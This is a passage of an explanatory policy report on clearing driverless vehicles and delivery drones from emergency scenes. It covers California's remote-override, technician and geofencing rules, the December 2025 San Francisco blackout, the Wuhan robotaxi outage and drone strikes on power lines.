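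From July 2028, California will have a separate rule for commercial driverless vehicles without manual controls. The operator's remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral so that an official can move it, make it move as the official directs, or turn it off and keep it stationary until the official decides otherwise. The DMV may not allow an operator to deploy vehicles that don't comply.

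The word "or" causes the same problem here as in the current law. A vehicle that is switched off and stationary is safer to work around, but it still blocks the street. Legislators partly addressed this by requiring the operator to immediately send a technician or a tow truck, whichever the official requests, if nobody can relocate the vehicle using these powers.

Zoox will need a way to release its parking brake remotely if it wants to rely on neutral. Tesla's position is less clear because the law gives a steering wheel and pedals as examples of manual controls but doesn't settle whether a joystick on a screen would count.

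### Sending a technician

Operators already send people to stuck cars. Waymo has a roadside assistance team that can talk to responders and move vehicles, and Zoox has a support team. Tesla says it may send staff to a severe incident.

From July 2028, California will require an operator to dispatch a local incident technician immediately when it learns that a vehicle is immobilised, is obstructing traffic or emergency access, or needs help on the spot. A 911 centre or an emergency response official will also be able to request a technician, over the same phone line or voice device that crews use to reach remote staff. The law counts traffic control and parking enforcement staff as emergency response officials for this purpose, so a city won't always need a police officer to make the request.

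The technician must be authorized to act for the company and able to drive or tow the vehicle away. Operators can use their own employees, a contractor with at least 50 technicians, or tow firms that already have arrangements with the highway patrol, local police or a transport department. Tow firms could be especially useful because they may have trucks nearby and their drivers are used to working at crash scenes.

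The law requires a technician to be "immediately dispatched" but sets no arrival time. It requires the DMV to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028 that account for location, traffic, the type of incident and the number of the operator's vehicles in the area. Operators can also face civil penalties. Even a fast technician will seldom be quicker than an officer who is already beside the car, so the new duty should help most with long blockages and with stalled cars that don't justify a police visit.

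### Austin, March 2026

The first 911 call about the shooting on West Sixth Street came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, an emergency medical service commander told a council meeting, The Austin Chronicle reported. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* used a bystander's video to time the removal of a Waymo car blocking a road. At the start, the car is sideways across the road and people are shouting at it to move. About 30 seconds in, a police officer arrives and scans the QR code with his phone. About 30 seconds later, he gets into the front seat. With Waymo on the line, he then takes nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes.

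A spokesperson for the ambulance service said the officer had followed established protocol, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

Even in this fast intervention, where everything worked, the officer spent about 90 seconds on the car, roughly two-thirds of it after he had got inside. California's 30-second limit would not have shortened that part, because it covers how quickly someone answers and sets no deadline for releasing the controls. Releasing them faster would require changes to the car's design and the operator's checks.

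The second blockage that night took longer to clear because police and firefighters kept waving at the cars before anyone contacted Waymo. A crew that calls as soon as the first hand signal fails could avoid most of that delay.

### Redwood City, August 2025

Just before 5 p.m. on 30 August 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in Woodside, near Redwood City. The flames jumped the freeway, and the highway patrol closed it in both directions. Officers turned stranded southbound drivers around and escorted them the wrong way back to an exit, according to The Almanac. A Waymo car with one passenger was among the stranded vehicles.

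The car first tried to continue south, then pulled onto the shoulder. Waymo's remote assistants tried but could not get it to leave, Briefly reported in its summary of TechCrunch's investigation. One of them then called a 911 dispatcher to ask for officers' help, according to The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026).

At some point a highway patrol officer called Waymo, which authorised him to take the wheel. He drove the car the wrong way off the freeway and parked it at a park-and-ride lot, where a private tow truck later collected it. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, reports that the officer needed about 30 minutes to access and move the car. Neither the senator's office nor the highway patrol gave times for the individual steps, so a minute-by-minute account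 like the one from Austin isn't possible.

The order of events still explains much of the difference. In Austin, the officer was beside the car, contacted Waymo directly and only had to drive it to a nearby garage. On Interstate 280, the remote assistants first tried to solve the problem themselves. They then asked for help through a 911 dispatcher, while the officers who could act on the request were dealing with a fire and a line of stranded drivers. The officer who took the job had to get authorisation from Waymo and drive against the normal direction of traffic with a passenger on board.

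Where the vehicle has to go also matters. On Nueces Street, Waymo's software only had to finish its U-turn, but getting off the freeway meant driving the wrong way, which the software would not normally do. Human drivers could do so on an officer's instruction. Once Waymo knew that its car could not, further remote attempts had little chance of success. Asking for an officer at that point would probably have saved more time than answering the officer's call faster.

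Sending a technician might not have saved anything. The freeway was closed in both directions, so anyone Waymo sent would have needed the highway patrol's help to reach the car, and the officer was already there.

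## Keeping vehicles out of an emergency area

Emergency crews have less to do if driverless vehicles never reach the scene. Since 1 July 2026, California officials have been able to close an area to these vehicles by sending the operator an emergency geofencing message. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map, and an operator's software can treat the streets inside it as closed.

### Sending a message

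The rules are in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces. The statute allows any emergency response official, including a dispatcher, police officer or firefighter, to send a message without anyone else's approval. There must be an emergency, defined as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A house fire or a ruptured gas main would qualify, but a street festival would not, because it is planned in advance.

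The message must identify a location and give an initial duration. The official can describe the location by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method. The official must base the duration on a reasonable assessment of the emergency and can extend it later. The statute does not require a radius or a boundary, so an operator that receives only an address has to guess how many streets its vehicles should avoid.

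The law lets officials contact operators through any "commonly available communication methods", which presumably include email, text messages and phone calls. But officials need to know where each operator receives its messages. Once an official gives notice that they want to send messages, the operator has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information. An agency that gave notice on the day the law took effect might have waited until mid-August, too late for San Francisco's gridlock on 4 July.

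When a message arrives, the operator has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". From July 2028, under the text of SB 1246 on GovBuddy, it must also acknowledge the message within the same two minutes. Until then, an official who hears nothing back cannot tell whether the operator is acting or hasn't read the message. The acknowledgement will confirm only that the message arrived, so the official still won't know whether the cars have left.

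These duties apply only to vehicles with no human operator on board. They cover driverless heavy trucks but not robotaxis with a safety driver.

### What has to happen within two minutes

The statute gives an operator two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but it sets no deadline for the vehicles to be gone. Press accounts often suggest that it does. Oitzman (2026), in *Tickets, geofences, and 1M miles*, writes that an operator must command its fleet to "entirely detour or leave the geofenced zone within two minutes". A Los Angeles Times report, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, says operators must "direct their fleets to leave an identified area within two minutes", which could mean either the order or the departure. *California's New Era for AV Safety* (2024), from HAAS Alert, a company that sells warning systems for emergency vehicles,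 wrongly describes the law as requiring officials to send messages, which is optional.

An operator that sends its order after 90 seconds has complied, even if one of its cars takes another 15 minutes to leave. A fire commander who has read only the press accounts might expect the street to be empty much sooner than it is.

The California DMV considered a stricter rule in April 2025. Its draft defined an "avoidance area" as a place where driverless vehicles could not operate until the agency that closed it allowed them back (California DMV, 2025). Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. The department agreed and rewrote the definition around the operator's duty to direct its fleet, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The *Order to Adopt* applies the same definition to vehicles in commercial service.

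The DMV's public statements sound tougher. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes a warning that vehicles "that violate this restriction may be subject to permit restrictions or suspension". That suggests the DMV may care whether cars stay out, but an operator could argue that it sent its order on time and had no further duty. Other enforcement is limited. Operators must certify that they comply with the phone-line and override rules before the DMV renews or expands a permit, but the certification does not cover geofencing. The civil penalties that cities can seek from July 2028 do not cover a late geofencing order either.

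### How long it takes to empty a street

Suppose someone reports a building fire at minute zero. Five minutes later, an official decides to close the surrounding streets and takes another minute to message one operator. The operator takes the full two minutes it is allowed. Its furthest car must then drive half a mile to leave the area, which takes two minutes at 15 mph in light traffic or ten minutes at 3 mph in heavy traffic. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much each step adds to the delay.

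| Step | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to close the area | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Writing and sending the message | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Operator directs its fleet | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Last car drives out | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |

In light traffic, the decision takes half of the total time. In heavy traffic, driving out takes longer than all the other steps combined. The step the law regulates takes only a fifth of the total time in light traffic and a ninth in heavy traffic. Cutting its limit from two minutes to 30 seconds would save 90 seconds.

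Stopping cars from entering is quicker than removing those already inside. A car heading towards the fire can turn away as soon as it receives the order, so cars should stop entering at about minute eight regardless of traffic, except those already on a street with no other exit.

Even that may be too late for the first crew. If the first engine arrives six minutes after the call, the message will only just have gone out. On these assumptions, a closure is more useful for the ambulances and engines that arrive later, and for hoses that have to stay in the road.

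The cheapest improvement would be to decide sooner whether to close the area. If a dispatcher made that decision one minute after the call, while sending out the first engine, every later step would happen four minutes earlier. Dispatchers would then also close streets for false alarms, but they could limit the disruption by making the initial closure short and extending it if the first crew finds a real fire.

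### How a closure can fail

An agency that has not registered with an operator may not know where to send a geofencing message. The law does not require an agency to register before sending one, so an officer could try the operator's emergency phone line. A phone call seems to fit the legal definition of a geofencing message, but the officer might have to persuade the operator of that during a fire. Registering the dispatch centre in advance would be safer, since it is staffed all night and hears about most emergencies first.

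A city with several operators has to notify all of them. If each needs a separate message that takes a minute to send, the third operator gets its message two minutes after the first. One email could reach all three if they all accept email, but the statute sets no common format. A tired dispatcher may also forget the smallest company.

Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill in July 2026 that would set national standards for keeping autonomous vehicles out of emergency areas. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes the bill as letting officials digitally block vehicles from emergency zones, while Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes officials issuing requests to avoid an area. If these are only requests, the bill would give officials less power than they already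 have in California.

Vehicles that are already trapped need a different remedy. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* A car with a flat battery or one hemmed in by traffic cannot obey an order to leave. The order may also do harm if the cars that can move leave by the street fire engines are using to get in. The statute refers to directions to "leave or avoid" an area, so an official could probably tell operators to keep new cars out while those inside stay where they are.

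An official can also draw the area too large. Doubling a circle's radius quadruples its area and roughly doubles the distance cars must drive to leave it. If San Francisco's 1,200 or so Waymo cars were spread evenly over the city's 47 square miles, a circle with a quarter-mile radius would contain about five of them. A circle with a half-mile radius would contain about 20 and divert more traffic onto the surrounding streets. An official who isn't sure how far a fire will spread may still prefer the larger circle. It would often be better to start with a small one and enlarge it in a second message, because clearing five cars quickly helps the crew more than clearing 20 slowly.

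Finally, a closure can expire while crews are still working. If a dispatcher sets a one-hour closure for a three-hour fire, someone has to remember to extend it. The DMV's 2025 draft would have prevented this by keeping the area closed until the agency reopened it, but an agency that forgot to do so would have left streets closed for no reason.

The draft had the better default. If a closure is forgotten, riders take a detour, and the operator has every reason to call and ask about it. If a closure expires early, a robotaxi may drive over a charged hose while the people who could have extended the closure are busy with the fire. Operators could prevent this by checking with the sender before reopening an area, but the law does not require them to.

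### Automatic feeds

Someone has to write and send a geofencing message during an emergency. Two kinds of data feed could automate part of that work.

A closure feed is a list of closed streets and lanes that a road agency publishes in a form software can read. An operator's system checks it continuously and plans routes around the closures. One feed can serve every operator, so the agency doesn't have to contact each company separately. Feeds work best for planned closures, such as roadworks and parades. The construction closure near Burlingame would have suited a feed better than an emergency message, because it wasn't an emergency. With an accurate feed, a car doesn't have to rely on recognising the cones when it gets there.

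A closure feed's map will be wrong if a road crew starts early or moves its cones without telling anyone. For a fire, somebody still has to decide to close the street and enter the closure in the system. The feed saves the minute or so it takes to send messages, but the decision still takes five minutes.

A position feed transmits the location of fire engines, ambulances and police cars, and ideally whether their emergency lights are on. An operator's software can then keep its vehicles away from a moving engine and treat the street around a parked one as closed. The closure lasts as long as the engine stays, so nobody at the scene has to set it or remember to extend it.

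How much time this saves depends on whether the feed also includes the engine's destination. If it does, and the engine leaves its station two minutes after the call, operators could start keeping cars away from the fire at minute two instead of minute eight. The last car would be out at minute four in light traffic and minute 12 in heavy traffic. If the feed contains only the engine's position, operators won't know which street to close until the engine is nearly there. But sharing destinations would give private companies the addresses of medical emergencies, and police have good reason not to broadcast where they are going.

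Position feeds have other gaps. They depend on equipment in every emergency vehicle, including those that neighbouring towns send to help. They also show only where the engines are, and a gas leak can make a whole block unsafe while the only engine is parked two streets away.

A feed probably would not legally replace the message either. A position signal alone includes no duration or instruction to leave, so it is unlikely to start the two-minute clock. The sensible arrangement is position feeds for the first few minutes, a message once an official knows which streets the crews need, and closure feeds for planned work.

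### Use since July 2026

The clearest examples of geofencing since the law took effect are planned closures, not emergency messages. For Fleet Week in October, San Francisco's transport agency kept Waymo and Zoox out of the Presidio, much of the Embarcadero and a large part of the Marina District. KQED reports that this was the city's first geofence for Fleet Week, although it had used the method for other big events, such as the Outside Lands music festival. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the city ruled out Waymo pickups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf.

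Fleet Week shows that a city and two operators can agree on a boundary when they have time to prepare. It is weak evidence that they could do so during a fire, when an official has minutes to draw the boundary and cars may already be inside it.

Waymo has also withdrawn all its cars from an area. In November, Waymo and Mayor Daniel Lurie announced a pause in Bay Area rides before a Thanksgiving storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A full pause avoids disputes over the boundaries of an emergency area, but it requires the emergency to be forecast.

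San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, told ABC7 San Francisco in July that "a lot of these things" in Mullin's bill were already in place in the city. The bill also covers a hotline and standard protocols for responders, so his remark does not show that the fire department was sending geofencing messages.

The statute does not require operators to disclose how many agencies have registered to send messages. Waymo reports training more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies, but those figures are not limited to California, and an agency can attend training without registering.

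Better evidence could come from the quarterly records that operators must send the DMV after July 2028, which should include their responses to geofencing messages. The law does not specifically require operators to report when the last car left the area, so the DMV would have to add that to learn how quickly the cars cleared it.

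## When a whole fleet stops at once

Clearing a stopped car may take a remote assistant, someone to answer the emergency line and a tow crew. An operator usually has enough staff to do this for one car or five. In a fleetwide failure, one cause stops many of the operator's vehicles at once, and there are too few people to clear them all. The best-documented case happened in San Francisco on Saturday, 20 December 2025.

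### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation owned by the local power company, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for more crews, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency, which runs the city's streets and buses, also wrote on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

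In its filing to the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo dated the trouble to later in the day. It acknowledged that some signals were dark by noon but wrote that its cars had no notable problems with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., it began recalling some cars because the outage had also hit its own facilities. Requests for remote help rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots. City dispatchers were already phoning Waymo's first responder line at around 3 p.m., so the city's difficulties probably began before the surge in requests.

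At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. City staff phoned Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, the second time to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

The other blocked fire response was in Chinatown. Dispatchers sent crews to a working fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m. and immediately sent operators a message to avoid the area, then another five minutes later. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car completely blocked Grant Avenue and stopped a later one. A dispatcher who called Waymo at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Operators were not yet required to act on such messages within two minutes, and a car waiting for help could not have left anyway.

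During the blackout, the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made the 1,593 stops reported in the company's filing, or nearly two each. Accounts often give the wrong number of stalled cars. SFCTA, for example, counts stops as cars when it describes more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled in the streets. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo knew of two of these that first responders had moved, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

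SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked the city's buses and trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these counts too low because staff put their other duties ahead of filing reports. The streets did not clear when Waymo stopped offering rides, and most of the reports came after that, between 6 and 8 p.m.

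Dispatchers called Waymo's line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes each. Even the shorter calls took up a lot of time on a day when 911 calls were up by about 40%. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company himself.

The mayor had also intervened during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers made five calls to Waymo, totalling 38 minutes, but got no effective response until he sent a text message. Waymo therefore had six months' warning that its emergency line could fail when the city was busy.

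### Why dark signals stopped the cars

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. The car stops and usually drives on when its turn comes. Sometimes it first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and waits at the intersection for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

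On 20 December, hundreds of Waymo cars met one dark signal after another, and a request that any single car would seldom send became common across the fleet. Once requests arrived faster than assistants could answer them, every car that sent one had to wait longer. The waiting cars held up traffic, including other Waymo cars, and the congestion probably led to more stops.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could handle most of them. But a car waiting for confirmation still held up the traffic behind it.

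Waymo has not explained why the surge came at about 5 p.m., hours after the first signals failed. The sun had just set, which may have made the unlit intersections harder for the cars to assess, but heavier evening traffic could also have caused the surge.

Before Waymo gave its account, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, the software might have rejected all the advice it received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting requests. Waymo's account suggests that its staff received more requests than they could handle, but poor sorting could have made the delays worse.

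Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers requests in the order they arrive, the first answer may go to a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting. It makes more sense to start with any line that has an ambulance in it, and to help the car at the front of each line first.

### What Waymo changed

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Waymo would not tell regulators how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the total number of stops at the end of that month. A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors questioned the company in public on 2 March.

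Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car or when it would add capacity. Without the length and location of each stop, the city cannot work out which fire stations or bus routes were most exposed.

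Since the blackout, Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. A Waymo product director told the hearing that staff can then mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark intersections without requesting confirmation (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also promised an open line of communication with the city during large events, more training for its emergency line staff and a system for putting urgent problems first.

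Marking the region should help most because it removes confirmation requests from the queue, but it also removes a safety check. Waymo created the confirmations because its software might misjudge an intersection, and pedestrians and other drivers are less predictable in a blackout. The thousands of successful crossings suggest that the risk is modest. However, the change helps only with dark signals, and the next fleetwide failure may have a different cause.

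### How long the queue takes to clear

Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty. If 1,500 cars needed help at the same moment and each request took three minutes, those assistants would need about 64 minutes to get through all 4,500 minutes of work. The average car would wait about half an hour.

The three-minute figure is an assumption, and Waymo would probably call it far too long. In its reply to Senator Markey, the company wrote that a typical exchange lasts "only seconds". The assistants also serve every other city where Waymo operates, so not all 70 would be available during a blackout in San Francisco.

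| Assumed time per request | 70 assistants available | 35 assistants available |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 11 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1 minute | 21 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 64 minutes | 129 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 107 minutes | 214 minutes |

These are worst cases, because the real stops happened over 11 hours. If each request takes three minutes, 70 assistants can answer 1,400 an hour. If all 1,593 stops had happened between 5 and 6 p.m., the assistants would have ended the hour fewer than 200 requests behind, and the last car would have waited about eight minutes. At 30 seconds per request, they could have answered 8,400 an hour and kept up easily.

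So the number of recorded stops does not by itself explain the backlog. There may have been many more requests than stops, since a car that got its answer in under two minutes would not have counted as stopped. Waymo may also have had fewer than 70 people available during the blackout, since that figure dates from two months later. Waymo matches each request with an assistant certified for that kind of task, so some staff may have been free but unable to help.

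Delays grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. If 1,600 three-minute requests arrive in an hour, the last car waits about nine minutes, but if 2,800 arrive, it waits an hour. Halving the number of requests shortens the queue as much as doubling the staff, without the need to call in more people.

### What Markey learned about remote staff

Waymo told Markey that about half its assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The Event Response Team, which arranges towing, is entirely in the US, so it includes at most about 35 of the 70 people on duty, and probably far fewer. In a blackout, dispatchers who need a car towed depend on that team.

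Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) noted that Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that distance adds delay and that people advising cars on American roads should hold American licences. The licence matters for the quality of the advice, but the delay hardly matters in a fleetwide failure. A message takes a median of 250 milliseconds to or from the Philippines, compared with 150 milliseconds within the United States, and the extra tenth of a second per message adds little when a car has already waited eight minutes for an answer.

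Tesla, Aurora and Zoox also told Markey that their remote staff work in the United States, but did not say how many there are. Waymo treated its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, although it gave the two figures needed to calculate an average. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

Waymo's fleet has since grown to almost 4,500 cars. Keeping February's ratio of one assistant to 43 cars would take about 105 assistants. The company expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves. That is reasonable for an ordinary day, but in a blackout the number of requests depends mostly on how many cars meet the same problem at once, which increases with the size of the fleet.

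### Other mass stoppages

Robotaxis had stopped in groups before the blackout. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled together in San Francisco's North Beach, and the company blamed wireless congestion from a music festival across the city. The cars were otherwise working, but they could not connect reliably to the people who were supposed to help.

A much larger stoppage took place in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more and that police blamed a "system failure".

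The cars stopped where they were, some in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to the Reuters text on GDN Online.

The cause is less certain. After about half an hour, an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and a professor at Tongji University thought a communications breakdown was the most likely explanation, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. If they were right, more remote assistants would not have helped. The cars needed to pull over by themselves, which American operators say their vehicles can do without a connection. The Wuhan outage is a good reason to test that claim with a hundred cars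 at once in traffic.

Crowds at the fireworks caused the gridlock that trapped Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. In a letter to the state, Mayor Lurie wrote that immobilised cars had blocked key streets and that shuttle buses were trapped in the gridlock (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026).

Waymo was only partly at fault. Fog, crowds and traffic would have made the evening difficult even without robotaxis, and KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* describes public criticism of the city's planning. But the robotaxis made it worse. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that they travel in long lines, and that if the first car doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

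Flooding stopped Waymo's cars again on 18 November 2026. Several caused traffic jams on flooded San Francisco streets before the company paused its service, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and already reduced its fleet, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record, a registry of AI incidents. The Thanksgiving pause began five days later, before the streets could flood, and Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that it would last indefinitely.

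### Preparing for the next one

After the blackout, SFMTA asked the state to make every operator write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and update it as the fleet grows. The stoppages so far show roughly what such a plan should contain.

The most urgent item is a rule for suspending service. Waymo stopped offering rides about 55 minutes after requests surged in December. If it had stopped at 3 p.m., when it was already recalling cars for its own reasons, it would have had two hours to get them off the streets. The rule could require a suspension when the wait for a remote assistant passes two minutes, the point at which the state counts a stop as a stoppage, or when traffic signals fail across a whole district.

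The plan also has to specify where the cars should go. An empty car heading for its depot still has to cross the dark intersections, and the depot may have no power. In December, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. That method is sound if the order comes while parking is still available and traffic is moving.

Suspending service early can leave people without a ride when they may need one most, such as during a power outage or before a storm. Smith and another law professor, Matt Wansley, have argued that emergency planning should account for cities that depend heavily on robotaxis. San Francisco still has buses and other taxis, so for now it makes sense to suspend service too early rather than too late.

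Outage data from the power company would let an operator act sooner. Waymo's new alert depends on its own cars having trouble, but PG&E may know that a substation has failed before the first car reaches a dark signal. The data would need to show which traffic signals have lost power, since a map of homes without electricity is only a rough guide to that.

The plan needs a list of trained staff who can start answering requests within minutes, including some qualified to deal with police and tow crews. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet is the most dependable option because it works even if nobody else can come in. A separate group should answer dispatchers, so that requests from cars cannot tie up the emergency line.

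Reserved communications would help the cars reach those people when many people nearby are using their phones. An operator could buy priority on one mobile network and keep a second network as a backup. Neither would help if the whole area lost service, so the cars must also be able to get out of traffic without instructions.

Retrieval crews are harder to add. Suppose each car takes 45 minutes to reach and remove. Ten crews would need nearly five hours for the 63 cars retrieved in the blackout, and seven and a half hours for 100 cars in Wuhan. Thirty crews could clear the 63 in about an hour and a half. Few operators will want to pay 30 crews to wait for a blackout, so the best option is probably to contract with local tow firms and station trucks in several districts before a storm or a big event.

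Finally, the operator and the city should practise together. SFMTA wants tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented emergency, and tests on the road where a city asks for them. In a useful exercise, dispatchers would send a closure message and make 20 calls to the operator while hundreds of simulated cars send requests for help, then repeat this with the mobile network down. San Francisco and neighbouring Contra Costa County have a federal grant that could pay for some of this planning, according to SFCTA.

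SFMTA has found that operators cooperate most readily when they are waiting for a permit decision, which is a good argument for making the exercises a condition of the permit.

### The duties from July 2028

California will require parts of such a plan from 1 July 2028. Under the text of SB 1246 on GovBuddy, an operator must have enough communications capacity, reserved or guaranteed by contract, for the largest number of remote sessions it expects to run at once. It must also have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident that needs them.

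The law sets no ratio of staff to vehicles, and the operator estimates the largest number of sessions from its own hazard analysis. An operator that didn't consider a citywide blackout could have planned for far too few sessions. But the duty to respond immediately does not depend on that estimate, so an operator overloaded as in December 2025 would probably be breaking the law even if it had followed its plan.

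The operator is exempt from this duty when a wider telecommunications failure outside its direct control cuts off the cars. A failure of its own servers would not qualify. The exemption is fair to the operator, but it also applies when an earthquake takes down the network, when the city may most need clear streets.

The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. These requirements do not cover remote assistants, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines.

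If a fleetwide failure may endanger traffic or impede emergency crews, the operator must immediately tell the affected cities and their dispatch centres where its vehicles are and what condition they are in. Where appropriate, it must also send local incident technicians to vehicles that remote staff cannot recover. In its guidelines on response times, the DMV must consider whether an operator has enough technicians for several incidents at once.

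The duty to give notice begins when a failure is "likely to cause" a substantial number of vehicles to stop, so an operator cannot wait until they have stopped. In December 2025, that could have meant a warning at around 5 p.m., about 14 minutes before the ambulance set out for Natoma Street. The law does not say what form the notice should take. A dispatcher with a map of stalled cars might have sent the ambulance another way, but a list of several hundred addresses read over the phone would have been useless.

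It does not define a "substantial number" either. The cause must also lie in shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system. The blackout should qualify because the cars were all waiting for the same remote staff. However, an operator could blame the power company. The gridlock of 4 July probably would not qualify, since the cars were stuck in traffic with flat batteries. The operator would still have to send technicians, but it would not have to warn the city that dozens more cars were about to stop.

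## Drones, delivery robots and utility crews

Police or firefighters usually deal with a robotaxi that blocks a street. But if a delivery drone lands on a power line, the electricity company's crew has to take the lead, because they cannot safely touch the drone until the company has made the line safe.

### A drone on a power line

In September 2022, a food delivery drone from Wing, which Alphabet owns, came down on an 11,000-volt overhead line in Browns Plains, Queensland, Australia. In a statement that DroneXL (2022) published, Wing called this a "precautionary controlled landing" and said it had immediately told Energex, which runs the local electricity network. Wing said the power went off two hours later.

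It is unclear what cut the supply. TechSpot's *Google lost a food delivery drone* reported that the drone struck the line, caught fire and cut the power, but the two-hour gap in Wing's account suggests that the landing itself may not have been the cause. About 2,000 customers lost power for around 45 minutes. An Energex spokesman said the outage would have been longer if the crew had needed to take the drone down, but it had already burned. He also said that the drone had fallen to the ground and that the network was undamaged, according to BusinessGhana's *Food delivery drone lands on power lines resulting in power outage*.

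Wing apologised, but it is unclear whether it paid Energex or the customers. No equipment needed replacing, so the main losses were the crew's time and about 1,500 customer-hours without electricity. The outage would be easy to leave off a bill because each of the 2,000 affected households and businesses lost power for less than an hour.

On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone caused a much smaller outage in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. After dropping off a delivery in a back garden, it climbed into a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. The drone, which weighs more than 80 pounds, then hit a power line and landed on a neighbour's garage, according to Power 97.3's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes Onto Michigan Garage After Snagging Wire* (2026). The local utility, DTE Energy, switched off the service line, helped Amazon's staff remove the drone that evening, and restored the power.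 The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* mentions only one nearby home losing power.

Whether the drone affected 2,000 customers or one household depended mostly on which wire it hit. A service line feeds a single building, while an 11,000-volt line can supply a whole neighbourhood. Amazon said it would pay for repairs and gave the affected family a $100 gift card, but it did not say whether it would also pay for DTE's crew.

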